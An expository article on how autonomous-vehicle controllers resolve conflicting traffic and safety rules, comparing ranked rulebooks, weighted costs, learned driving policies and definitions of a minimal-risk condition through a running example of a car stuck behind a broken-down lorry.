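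One remedy is to split the rule. Suppose "do not stand in the lane for more than a minute" ranks above the centre-line rule, and "do not stand in the lane at all" ranks below it. The car then waits if it expects the lane to clear within a minute. Otherwise, it passes wide.

### When a best action must exist

If the controller has a finite list of options, a best one always exists, because each step of the elimination keeps at least one. But a car can steer and brake by any amount, so its real options are not a finite list. Wongpiromsarn (2026) proves in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that a best choice still exists if two conditions hold. The set of options must be non-empty and compact, which here means bounded and including its own limits. The scores must also change continuously, with a known limit on how fast they can change.

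A simple case breaks the second condition. Suppose the top rule scores 0 if the car stays more than 1.5 m from people and 1 otherwise, and the next rule is to cross the line as little as possible. Passing at 1.51 m is better than passing at 1.52 m, and 1.501 m is better still, but at exactly 1.5 m the car breaks the top rule. A slightly smaller distance above 1.5 m is always better, so there is no best option. If the score instead grows gradually with how far the car falls short of 1.5 m, passing at exactly 1.5 m scores 0 and is the best option.

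Finding the best option in time is a separate problem. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm divides the range of options into boxes and evaluates the centre of each. It assumes a limit on how fast a score can change, which bounds the score everywhere else in the box. The algorithm discards boxes that cannot contain a best option, splits some of the others and evaluates the remaining boxes on the next rule. If time runs out, it returns an option and a bound on how far that option falls short on each rule. This suits a car that must act by a deadline, but the bound is valid only if the assumed limit is right. In real traffic, a small change in timing can turn a near miss into a crash, so a score may change faster than the limit allows.

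### What incomparable rules leave undecided

Suppose the rule about people outranks the rules about standing in the lane and crossing the centre line, but nobody has ranked those two against each other. Squeezing past is then worse than either waiting or passing wide. Waiting and passing wide are incomparable, so either counts as a best action, and the rulebook gives no reason to prefer one.

Censi and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage. A regulator can settle a few priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers, who may then add priorities, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference settled in the original rulebook, although adding a rule anywhere above the bottom could.

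As Wongpiromsarn notes, a rulebook can always be refined into a complete order in this way, and any best action under the complete order is also best under the original. This guarantees that there is an action, but which one can depend on how the rulebook is refined. Two manufacturers could faithfully refine the same lorry rulebook, yet one company's cars would pass wide and the other's would wait. A controller that left the pair unranked and chose again in every cycle could also switch back and forth between passing and waiting.

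### Relaxing the rules from the bottom up

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* turns the ranking into a procedure for a planner with constraints. The planner first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules and keeps the other groups strict. If that fails, it relaxes only the next group up, then both groups together, then the group above them, and so on until it finds a path. In the lorry example with the centre-line rule ranked lowest, the planner fails on the first attempt and finds option B on the second.

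With $N$ groups, there are up to $2^N$ combinations to try. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen groups. Twelve groups give 4,096 combinations, although most scenes should need only the first few.

The researchers tested the procedure in simulation with eight rules. Clearance from pedestrians ranked highest and minimum speed lowest, with lane keeping and comfort tied just above it. In one scene, a parked car took up part of the lane while another vehicle drove alongside. The required clearances grew with speed, so no path satisfied every rule. The planner relaxed the minimum speed rule, with a violation score of 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1, and drove through slowly while keeping all the other rules.

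In another scene, similar to the lorry example, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked car. The planner again relaxed the minimum speed, but this time the vehicle stopped behind the parked car and stayed there. This was correct under the ranking, since the vehicle broke only the lowest-ranked rule. The researchers did not want it to stay there, so they relaxed lane keeping by hand. The vehicle then went round the parked car, with scores of 0.058 for leaving its lane and 0.359 for driving too slowly.

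*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, the extended version, adds an online planner that sees only 20 m ahead. This planner stopped even in the scene where the original had driven through slowly, and the researchers had to move the parked car slightly to the side before the planner would pass it. They suggest adding a rule to reach the goal, ranked above lane keeping. The online planner also took about 0.9 seconds per step on a desktop computer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 12.5 m. The code was a prototype, and faster software would reduce the delay.

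Censi and colleagues avoided such stops in their overtaking test by ranking a rule against being blocked above all the others. Their car always went round the stationary vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, and stayed in its lane but passed too close when the order was reversed. In the lorry case, this ranking would be dangerous if the car could only get past by driving close to the driver, because it would do so rather than wait. The progress rule seems to belong below the safety of people and above lane keeping, which is roughly where the extended paper would put it.

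### Folding the ranking into one number

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* avoids trying combinations by turning the whole ranking into a single reward. Let $s_i$ be the margin by which a path keeps rule $i$, negative if the path breaks it and scaled to lie between $-a/2$ and $a/2$. The reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^{\,N-i+1}\,\text{step}(s_i) + \tfrac{1}{N}\,s_i\right), \qquad a > 2$$

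where the step function is 1 if the path keeps the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Keeping a rule always earns more than keeping all the rules below it together. With three rules and the paper's value of $a = 2.01$, they are worth 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01.

Suppose the rule about people ranks first, the rule about standing in the lane second and the rule about the centre line third. Leaving aside the small margin terms, waiting keeps the rules about people and the line, for a reward of 10.13. The reward is 12.16 for passing wide and 6.05 for squeezing past, so the car passes wide. If the last two rules swap places, the rewards for waiting and passing wide also swap, and the car waits. The paper proves that the margins can never overturn the ranking.

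The planner first chains together five moves, each combining hard braking or acceleration with one of three steering angles, and picks the best of the 7,776 possible paths. It then adjusts that path gradually to increase the reward, using a smooth curve in place of the step function.

In the simulated tests, a car approached a stationary vehicle from behind. Its rules ranked avoiding collisions first, then not crossing solid lines, then not crossing dashed lines, with keeping above a minimum speed near the bottom. When the car was going too fast to stop and the next lane had a gap, it crossed the dashed line. When another vehicle filled the gap, the car crossed the solid line onto the shoulder. At a lower speed it stopped, as described earlier, because this ranking requires it to stop whenever it can do so safely. Behind the lorry, it would therefore wait for the recovery truck, however long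 that took, rather than pass wide.

Planning took 0.09 to 0.11 seconds on average in the six scenarios, and never more than 0.133 seconds, on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The timings come from one run of each scenario, and the planner received the other vehicles' future movements as input. They show that ranking the rules need not make planning slow, but they are little evidence of how the planner would handle wrong forecasts.

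This reward also differs from a true lexicographic choice in that it mostly counts whether a path breaks a rule, not how badly. Suppose a collision is unavoidable, and the car can either stay in its lane and hit a van at 10 m/s or cross the line, gain braking distance and hit it at 2 m/s. A lexicographic controller with a score for impact speed chooses the gentler crash. Under the reward, neither path earns the points for avoiding a collision, but staying in the lane earns the points for not crossing the line, so the path with the harder crash scores higher.

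Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, 2026) take into account how badly each rule is broken. They point out that, in general, no single number can reproduce a lexicographic order when scores vary continuously. They therefore round each score to one of a limited number of steps and combine the steps into one number, with the top rule in the leading digits.

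With invented grades from 0 to 9, waiting might score 9 for standing in the lane, passing wide 4 for crossing the line, and squeezing past 5 for its distance from the driver. If the rule about people ranks first, standing second and the line third, the options become 090, 004 and 500, and passing wide has the smallest number. If the last two rules are swapped, the options become 009, 040 and 500, and waiting has the smallest number. Halder and colleagues do the same with binary digits, so an ordinary optimiser that minimises a single number can find the path. Their example also involves a broken-down vehicle, and the best path crosses the lane boundary, passes the vehicle and returns to the lane.

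### Supervising a controller that has learned to drive

Normative supervisors apply the idea of a lesser violation to controllers that learn their behaviour by trial and error. In a design by Neufeld and colleagues, the supervisor is a separate program that stores the rules in a formal logic and checks the available actions against them at each step. It sends the compliant actions to the learned controller, which takes the one with the highest learned value. When no action complies, the supervisor sends the actions with the least serious violations.

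Engineers can change the rules in such a program without retraining the controller. But the supervisor still needs a way to determine which violation is least serious, so engineers must choose a ranking for the case of the lorry, as they would with any other planner. The supervisor may also give the learned controller actions its training didn't cover, since a controller that has seldom crossed a centre line has had little practice at getting back across it.

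### Trivial breaches at the top

Under a strict ranking, any difference on the top rule outweighs all the rules below it. If passing wide left the lorry driver 1.49 m of space instead of 1.5 m, the missing centimetre would outweigh any length of wait. The problem is worse when the scores measure risk. Suppose passing wide carries a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the driver and waiting carries none. The car then waits even if the centre-line rule is ranked last, because the two options no longer tie on the top rule. Real risks almost never tie exactly, so the lower rules would hardly ever affect the decision.

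Wongpiromsarn deals with this by giving each rule a tolerance. If $q_i$ is the risk of breaking rule $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the largest acceptable risk, the controller compares only the excess:

$$e_i = \max(q_i - \gamma_i,\ 0)$$

Neither option exceeds a tolerance of one in 100,000 on the top rule, so the choice depends on the rule about standing in the lane, and the car passes wide. Rules can measure risk differently. A comfort rule might use the average outcome, while a collision rule might use the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, because a rare disaster may barely change an ordinary average.

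The tolerance has to be small because accepted risks add up over a fleet. If cars made 100,000 passes at the limit in this example, they would hit one person on average. Wongpiromsarn's method takes the tolerance as an input, so someone still has to decide how much risk to a person is acceptable to let a car proceed.

The same oversensitivity appears when engineers use a ranking to judge a drive afterwards. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* fails a drive if its planner can find a path that is even slightly better. The researchers acknowledge that this could fail too many acceptable drives, and suggest a "provisional pass" for borderline cases.

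### Small errors that flip the choice

Small measurement errors can also have large effects on a ranked choice. Suppose the far kerb lets the car clear the lorry driver by at most 1.5 m. If the sensors place him a centimetre closer than he is, passing wide appears to break the top rule, so the car waits. If the next reading is a centimetre the other way, the car sets off. On a wider road, the planner can often allow for the error by moving the car over another centimetre.

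A tolerance of 10 cm makes both readings acceptable, but readings around 1.4 m now cause the same problem. Rounding the scores, as Halder and colleagues do, also removes small differences within a step but not at its edges. Scoring the risk over all the driver's possible positions should work better than scoring a single estimate, because one noisy reading changes the score less. But two options can still lie close to a limit, so the planner would also need a safeguard against dithering.

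### Justifying the order

An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how much can depend on the order of the rules. Their planner was driving a car at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and moved slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed almost 13 m to stop, so it could not avoid a collision. When one rule covered all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

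The second order reduces the company's liability but makes the impact harder. The mathematics works equally well for both orders and cannot justify either. Censi and colleagues think the only ranking beyond dispute is that people's safety comes first. They want regulators to settle the main priorities on safety and liability after public debate.

Designers can avoid ranking some rules by putting them in the same group. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* compares paths that tie on all higher groups by their largest score within the group, which requires a common scale for the scores. Censi and colleagues also allow a weighted sum. They tried one for a car that had to pass a stationary vehicle and change lanes before a junction, and changing a single weight changed the car's path.

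Grouping therefore brings back weighted penalties, but only among the rules in the group. With the earlier penalties for the lorry example, waiting 600 seconds has a penalty of 60 and passing wide has a penalty of 40, so the car passes. If the recovery truck is five minutes away, the penalty for waiting falls to 30 and the car stays where it is. The length of the wait now affects the decision, which it didn't under the strict order, while the rule about people still outranks both rules in the group.

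## Do outcome-based controllers avoid deadlock, and at what cost?

An outcome-based controller scores the expected results of each action and takes the action with the best score. It forbids nothing, so it always has an action to take, although that action can be to stand still, cycle after cycle. But it can also break any rule, including one that protects people, if the other terms in the score are large enough.

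### Why there is always an answer

Let $p(o \mid a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $C(o)$ the cost of that outcome. The controller chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in A} \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, C(o)$$

The controller picks the action with the lowest penalty, so it finds an answer whenever its finite list contains at least one action. The penalties must be finite, because if breaking any rule carried an infinite penalty, all three options behind the broken-down lorry would tie and the controller would again have no way to choose.

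Planners that compute a path by optimisation get the same guarantee from slack variables, the penalised allowances described earlier. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that a rule treated this way normally holds, but when no path can satisfy every rule, the planner can break it and incur a very high penalty.

Whether the car keeps the rule in normal conditions depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose cutting into a person's clearance reduces the car's penalty for swerving by 5 units per metre. A linear clearance penalty of 10 units per metre outweighs that gain, so the car keeps its distance. With a quadratic penalty of $10w^2$ for a shortfall of $w$ metres, the net change is $10w^2 - 5w$, which is lowest at $w = 0.25$. The car then passes 25 cm too close even though it had a lawful path. A penalty of $1{,}000w^2$ shrinks the shortfall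 to 2.5 mm, but no quadratic penalty removes it. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) shows that, with linear penalties, the planner keeps the rules whenever it can if the penalty per unit of violation exceeds the rules' Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the car would gain by relaxing each rule slightly.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses quadratic penalties anyway, because its solver handled them more reliably. The planner, a research prototype from the self-driving lorry company Torc Robotics, sorts nine families of rules into four tiers, from safety down to efficiency, with weights that differ by orders of magnitude. In 150 simulated scenes based on recorded traffic, it relaxed its route rule in about 17% of time steps, its road-edge rule in 4.9% and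 its collision-distance rule in 2.5%. The planner therefore does relax rules in the top tier, although falling short of a safe distance is not a crash.

The planner can also fail to find a solution in time, so it needs a fallback even when a solution always exists. Half of the calculations took less than about 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. In 0.58% of cases the solver failed or missed its accuracy target, and the vehicle braked gently instead. When limited to 90 milliseconds, the solver returned the best path it had found by then, and no calculation took longer than 104 milliseconds.

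### Pricing the lorry's three options

The car behind the lorry can wait for 600 seconds (A), pass wide with 40 m over the centre line (B), or squeeze past half a metre too close to the driver (C). A weighted cost makes these comparable:

$$\text{cost} = a \times \text{metres too close} + b \times \text{metres over the line} + c \times \text{seconds standing}$$

| Weights | A: wait | B: pass wide | C: squeeze past | Choice |
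|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=100,\ b=1,\ c=0.1$ | 60 | 40 | 50 | Pass wide |
| $a=100,\ b=1,\ c=0.05$ | 30 | 40 | 50 | Wait |
| $a=100,\ b=1.5,\ c=0.1$ | 60 | 60 | 50 | Squeeze past |

The worrying result is in the third row. When a designer raises $b$ from 1 to 1.5 to make the car follow the centre-line rule more strictly, the car now drives within a metre of a person, even though the weight that protects him hasn't changed.

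The weights determine how much of one outcome the controller will trade for another. In the first row, one metre of clearance is worth 100 m over the line or 1,000 seconds of standing still, so a minute's delay justifies passing 6 cm closer to the driver. Hardly anyone would write that down as a policy, yet it follows from three weights that each look reasonable. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) reports a similar effect in a simulation where a pedestrian's detected position suddenly shifted by a metre. Different penalty weights made the controller relax different limits, and one choice produced a more cautious response. Finding weights that enforce the intended priorities becomes harder as the number of slack variables grows.

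Making $a$ much larger helps, but it does not turn the weights into a ranking. With $a=1{,}000$, squeezing past carries a penalty of 500. If oncoming traffic rules out passing wide, the car will still squeeze past once it expects to wait more than 5,000 seconds, whereas a lexicographic controller that ranks people first would keep waiting. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that in their planner, too, a large enough gain in a low tier can outweigh a breach in a high one.

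So far the formula assigns weights to breaches, which are only a stand-in for outcomes. To weigh outcomes, the controller also needs their probabilities. Suppose a head-on crash has a weight of 1,000,000 and passing wide on a straight road carries a one-in-a-million chance of one. With the first row's weights, B rises from 40 to 41 and is still the best option. On a blind bend, the chance might be one in 50,000, which raises B to 60. A controller that uses the straight-road figure on the bend will still score B at 41 and pass wide.

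Such errors are hard to find by testing. To be about 95% sure that the risk is below one in 50,000, engineers would need roughly 150,000 passes without a crash. A car can follow a rule against crossing the line on a blind bend without such an estimate, although it still has to recognise the bend.

### When waiting wins every time

The table's costs are for a controller that counts all 600 seconds of the wait, but many planners calculate only a few seconds ahead. With a 5-second horizon and the first row's weights, waiting has a cost of 0.5. Passing wide at 5 m/s covers 25 m over the line in that time and has a cost of 25. The car waits, and the next cycle produces the same comparison. After 400 seconds, the total cost of waiting has reached what passing would have cost, but the car remains deadlocked because the controller, which selects an action in every cycle, leaves past waiting out of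 the comparison.

A longer horizon prevents deadlock only if the controller forecasts the wait correctly. If it always predicts that the recovery truck will arrive in five minutes, the penalty is always 30 for waiting and 40 for passing wide, so it keeps waiting.

Designers could increase the penalty for each second of standing, $c$, the longer the car has stood. If $c$ starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.01 a minute, then after four minutes a forecast of five more minutes' standing carries a penalty of 42, and the car passes wide. But if oncoming traffic prevents that, the penalty for the same forecast reaches 51 after seven minutes, and the car squeezes past the driver. The rising penalty pushes the car towards whatever option remains, even if it is unsafe.

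Near-ties also remain. With $c=0.07$, waiting has a cost of 42 and passing wide has a cost of 40, so the controller switches to waiting if its estimate of the wait drops by 30 seconds. Winfield's robot dithered over near-ties like this one. A weighted cost can guard against dithering by including a penalty for abandoning a manoeuvre, but that penalty is one more weight to set.

### Which rules should have a price?

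Gerdes and Thornton argue that a car needs both absolute constraints and costs. They compare constraints to deontology, the branch of ethics that judges actions by duties, and costs to consequentialism, which judges them by results. They would make avoiding collisions a constraint and treat traffic laws as costs.

The argument for making collision avoidance a strict requirement is partly mathematical. A designer could penalise hitting a pedestrian a million times more than turning the wheel sharply, but optimisers work poorly with such unequal weights and can produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. It's cleaner to require that the car avoid the collision, however abrupt the steering.

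Gerdes and Thornton also doubt that a car knows enough to minimise harm. A laser scanner produces a much poorer picture than human sight, and software may misjudge what an object is or which way it faces, so a detailed calculation of injuries would rest on guesses. Even accurate calculations could have perverse effects. They repeat an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists chooses the one wearing a helmet because he is more likely to survive. Cars that did this systematically would discourage people from wearing helmets.

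They therefore propose three rules that require the car only to classify objects. The car should not hit pedestrians or cyclists, should not hit other vehicles unless that is needed to keep the first rule, and should not hit anything else unless that is needed to keep the first two. They accept that these rules will sometimes lead to more total harm, since a pedestrian's minor injury might harm society less than serious property damage.

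Gerdes and Thornton think traffic laws are different because human drivers already weigh them against other goals. For example, people cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked vehicle, and other drivers expect them to. Gerdes and Thornton's simulation placed an obstacle in the car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. When the car was forbidden to cross the lane boundaries, or heavily penalized for it, it stopped and stayed there, adding to the obstruction for traffic behind. With a low penalty for crossing the dividing line in a passing zone, it went round on the left. When the oncoming lane was too hazardous, it could use the shoulder.

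The simulation shows that soft lane boundaries can end a deadlock, but the designers set the penalty for crossing the line to suit each stretch of road. Where a driver cannot see far enough ahead, Gerdes and Thornton would keep that penalty high however long the car is stuck. A car with this controller therefore needs to judge how far ahead it can see before it can set the penalty correctly.

### A planner that limits and distributes risk

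Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, take the approach that Gerdes and Thornton doubted, and estimate harm directly. Their planner generates many candidate paths. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that forecasts each person's or vehicle's position as a spread of possibilities. The harm depends mainly on how much a collision would change each party's speed:

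$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_1 - \mathbf{v}_2 \rVert$$

Here $m$ is mass, and the last factor is the two parties' relative speed, which depends on both speeds and the angle of impact. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg person at 5 m/s, the person's speed changes by about 4.8 m/s and the car's by about 0.2 m/s. A curve fitted to American crash records converts the change in speed into harm. The model leaves out personal characteristics such as age and gender.

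The planner then combines four principles into a single cost of risk:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk to everyone involved, $J_E$ measures how unequally a path spreads that risk, and $J_M$ is the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely. $J_R$ reduces the weight given to road users who are responsible for the danger, but never to zero.

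The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If at least one path meets this limit and the other requirements, the planner discards the rest and minimises the sum of $J_{\text{risk}}$ and penalties for discomfort and lost time. For instance, it will stay behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would exceed the limit. If no path qualifies, it minimises $J_{\text{risk}}$ alone until an acceptable path appears, so it always returns a path.

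Either case can still leave a car stationary. If waiting is the only option within the risk limit, the car will wait however heavily lost time is weighted. If no option is within the limit, lost time no longer counts, and the car stays put as long as standing still has the lowest modelled risk. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a car that accepts no residual risk will freeze, so the limit has to be above zero. They leave the limit's value and the weights to public debate.

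The ethical planner, with equal weights, was tested in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" version that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the ethical planner kept the risk to its own car close to the selfish version's and lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Simulated accidents followed much the same pattern, except that total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners.

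The simulation is decent evidence that the weights can shift risk away from vulnerable people, but weak evidence about conflicts on real roads. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, which meant leaving out the responsibility principle. The model covered uncertainty about where other road users would go, but not errors in detecting them. The comparison measured risk and harm, but not how often the car got stuck.

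Whose risk a planner counts matters as much as the weights it uses. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that planners often define risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle, and proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users. In the lorry example, squeezing past carries almost no risk for the passenger but is the most dangerous option for the man standing beside the lorry.

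### Policies that learn the trade-offs

A controller can learn from costs beforehand instead of comparing them on the road. In reinforcement learning, it trains on rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. The trained controller (a "policy") maps each situation directly to an action. It always produces an action, but the exchange rates between costs are now hidden in the training.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked those exchange rates in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine published reward functions they could compare this way, seven gave the car that crashed a higher score. They also calculated how often a car would have to crash before each function scored staying parked higher. In all nine cases, that crash rate was at least as high as their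 estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine functions was for a racing game.

If a successful trip earns 10 and staying parked earns 0, a penalty of 90 for crashing makes driving and staying parked equally good when one trip in ten ends in a crash. To lower that break-even point to one crash in a million trips, the penalty has to be about 10 million. Smaller penalties are tempting because one that large can teach a policy never to move early in training, when it crashes often. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

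Later policies still get stuck. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a simulated version of Tartu, Estonia, where many copies of the same policy drove together. On test routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car became blocked in 17% of scenarios. Sometimes it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, and both braked but neither gave way. In other cases it stopped partway through a tight turn that it had room to finish, perhaps because its training roads had no such turns.

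The policy's rules also had a gap. The designers penalised crossing a red stop line, but drew the line only across the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car went round the line through the oncoming lane. The penalty was lenient even when it applied. In the tests, crossing the line carried a penalty of 1 and each waypoint earned a reward of 0.25, so four waypoints made up for running a red light.

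End-to-end policies can freeze even when no explicit rule requires them to stop. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) describes simulated cars that slowed down at an obstacle and never set off again. On one route, its new training method raised the share of the route completed from 25% to 67%, but the car still ended up blocked. In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy* (2026), a car driven by a learned policy stopped at the edge of a car park and lost track of its parking space. A hand-written rule forced it to reverse, which brought the space back into view, and the car parked.

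*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested whether driving software goes and stops when it should. In one set of simulations, two parked cars left a gap that narrowed from 3.64 m to nothing. When the gap was too narrow, a learned policy called SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 runs, while a hand-written expert program stopped in all 12. On the usual driving score, which multiplies the distance completed by a penalty for infractions, SimLingo averaged 52.2 and the expert program 37.8. A team that selected software by this score would therefore favour the policy that hit the cars.

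Bulat and colleagues propose a fairer measure, which averages the share of passable gaps that the car gets through cleanly and the share of impassable gaps where it stops. A car that always stops scores 0.5. Across the kinds of scene where stopping was sometimes right, the expert program averaged 0.74 and the best learned policy 0.60. Learned policies that reliably stopped at a closed gap still rarely waited for a break in oncoming traffic, which the car must do to pass the lorry. Two retrained versions of a warehouse robot showed the same trade-off between passing and stopping, getting through more gaps but no longer stopping at the closed ones.

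These results don't show that hand-written rules would do better on real roads, where no one can anticipate every scene. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design because it found human values so hard to codify. The lorry's three weights illustrate some of this difficulty. A learned policy still makes trade-offs, but they are harder to inspect. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner records in every cycle which rules it relaxed and by how much, so an engineer can find a bad trade-off and correct it. A network that maps camera images to steering keeps no such record unless its designers add one.

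### Absolute limits with costs inside them

A common compromise is to set a few absolute limits and minimise cost among the actions that respect them:

$$\min_{a \in A} \ \mathbb{E}[C \mid a] \quad \text{subject to}\ \rho_r(a) \le L_r \ \text{for each rule}\ r\ \text{with an absolute limit}$$

In the lorry example, the designer might keep the penalty for passing closer than 1.5 m but forbid anything under 1.2 m. The shortfall can then be at most 0.3 m, which rules out passing at 1.0 m whatever the weights. The first two rows of the table don't change. In the third, the car no longer drives close to the driver, but waiting and passing wide now tie at 60, so the controller needs its safeguard against switching back and forth between them.

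Each absolute limit makes the car more predictable, because engineers can state in advance something it will not choose to do, but it can again leave the car with no permitted action. If the lorry driver walks up to the waiting car, no available action keeps him 1.2 m away, and the planner needs a second stage. In that stage, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner minimises risk alone. Hajieghrary and colleagues avoid the problem by making only physical bounds absolute, such as maximum braking and steering, but people's safety then depends on the weights.

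Companies similarly combine learned driving with a separate check. NVIDIA describes the software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end system for ordinary driving with a conventional safety system running alongside it. Waymo writes in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that a learned model in its robotaxis proposes paths and a separate onboard layer verifies them. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). These are the companies' own accounts, and Waymo has a commercial interest in casting doubt on rivals that rely on a single network.

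The case for a separate checker is that engineers can test it more thoroughly, because judging a proposed path is a narrower task than inventing one. That advantage is smaller if the checker is a learned system, as Waymo (2026) says its checker is. A checker that relies on the same faulty detections as the driving model may also approve the model's mistakes.

The check can also reject every path. In the research system *AutoAgent0* (2026), a rule-based verifier checks the paths that an end-to-end policy proposes. If none passes, a second planner generates and revises recovery paths. If that planner also finds no acceptable path, the usual fallback for road vehicles is to stop.

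## What counts as a minimal-risk condition?

A car that stops because it has no acceptable path has not necessarily reached a minimal-risk condition (MRC). The usual definitions require the car to be stable and stationary, and the stop to reduce the risk of a crash. They don't specify how low the risk must be or where the car may stop. A stop on a wide hard shoulder clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a stop in the middle lane of a motorway does, because the definitions don't specify what "minimal" is relative to.

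### How the definition changed

The 2021 edition of the ISO and SAE taxonomy (SAE J3016) defines a minimal-risk condition (MRC) as a "stable, stopped condition" that a person or an automated driving system (ADS) may bring about to make a crash less likely if the trip "cannot or should not be continued". ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), the international standard for the manoeuvres that lead to an MRC, uses the same definition. The 2018 edition of the taxonomy, as it appears in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), required only "a condition", so a car still moving slowly along the shoulder could have qualified.

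BSI's first definition, from January 2020, required a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", so the car had to find the best state. Five months later, BSI relaxed this to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk, which means the car only has to find a state that is better than driving on. Since 2022, the risk has included "other loss" besides collisions.

BSI's two examples show that the right way to stop depends on the place and the fault. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed shuttle in a town might stop immediately if its forward lidar is damaged, because it can no longer reliably detect what is ahead, and driving on to find a better place could do more harm than stopping.

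### Minimal compared with what?

Suppose a car on a motorway loses its side sensors. In this invented example, the crash risk is 10 in 10,000 if the car drives on to its destination, 4 in 10,000 if it stops in its lane, and 12 in 10,000 if it moves to the shoulder without being able to see sideways. With working sensors, moving to the shoulder would have carried a risk of 1 in 10,000. Stopping in the lane is the safest of the damaged car's three options, but it is four times as risky as moving to the shoulder would have been with working sensors.

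The last two comparisons can be written down exactly. For each stopping place $s$, let $r_{\text{now}}(s)$ be the total risk of getting there and standing there with the ADS in its current state, and $r_{\text{sound}}(s)$ the same risk with a fully working ADS. Damage to the ADS can only make the best option worse:

$$\min_s r_{\text{sound}}(s) \;\le\; \min_s r_{\text{now}}(s)$$

In the example, the left side is 1 in 10,000 and the right side is 4. The difference comes from the automated driving system (ADS), because the rest of the car works and the shoulder is free.

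### Why Level 4 can become true by definition

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, argues that J3016 measures an MRC against what the damaged system can do, and that this erases the difference between two levels of automation. At Level 3, the ADS drives but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the ADS needs no such person within its operational design domain (ODD). The argument runs as follows:

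1. When a trip cannot continue, a Level 3 system may need its human user to reach an MRC. A Level 4 system has to reach one itself.
2. J3016 lets the MRC vary with the type and extent of the system's failure, its ODD and the conditions on the road. An MRC is then whatever state this ADS can reach in its present circumstances.
3. An ADS always reaches the state that it can reach, so it always achieves an MRC.
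4. Reliably achieving an MRC without human help is the definition of Level 4. Any ADS that reliably stops when the human does not respond is therefore Level 4, and Level 3 no longer exists.

This conclusion contradicts ordinary usage. The standard example of a Level 3 feature has long been one that stops the car when the person fails to take over, but does not always move it to the shoulder.

Step 2 is the most open to dispute, because the sentence in J3016 could mean only that different faults justify different stops, which nobody denies. Even then, the definition sets no lower limit, so a manufacturer whose cars can only stop in their lane could still claim that an in-lane stop is their minimal-risk condition.

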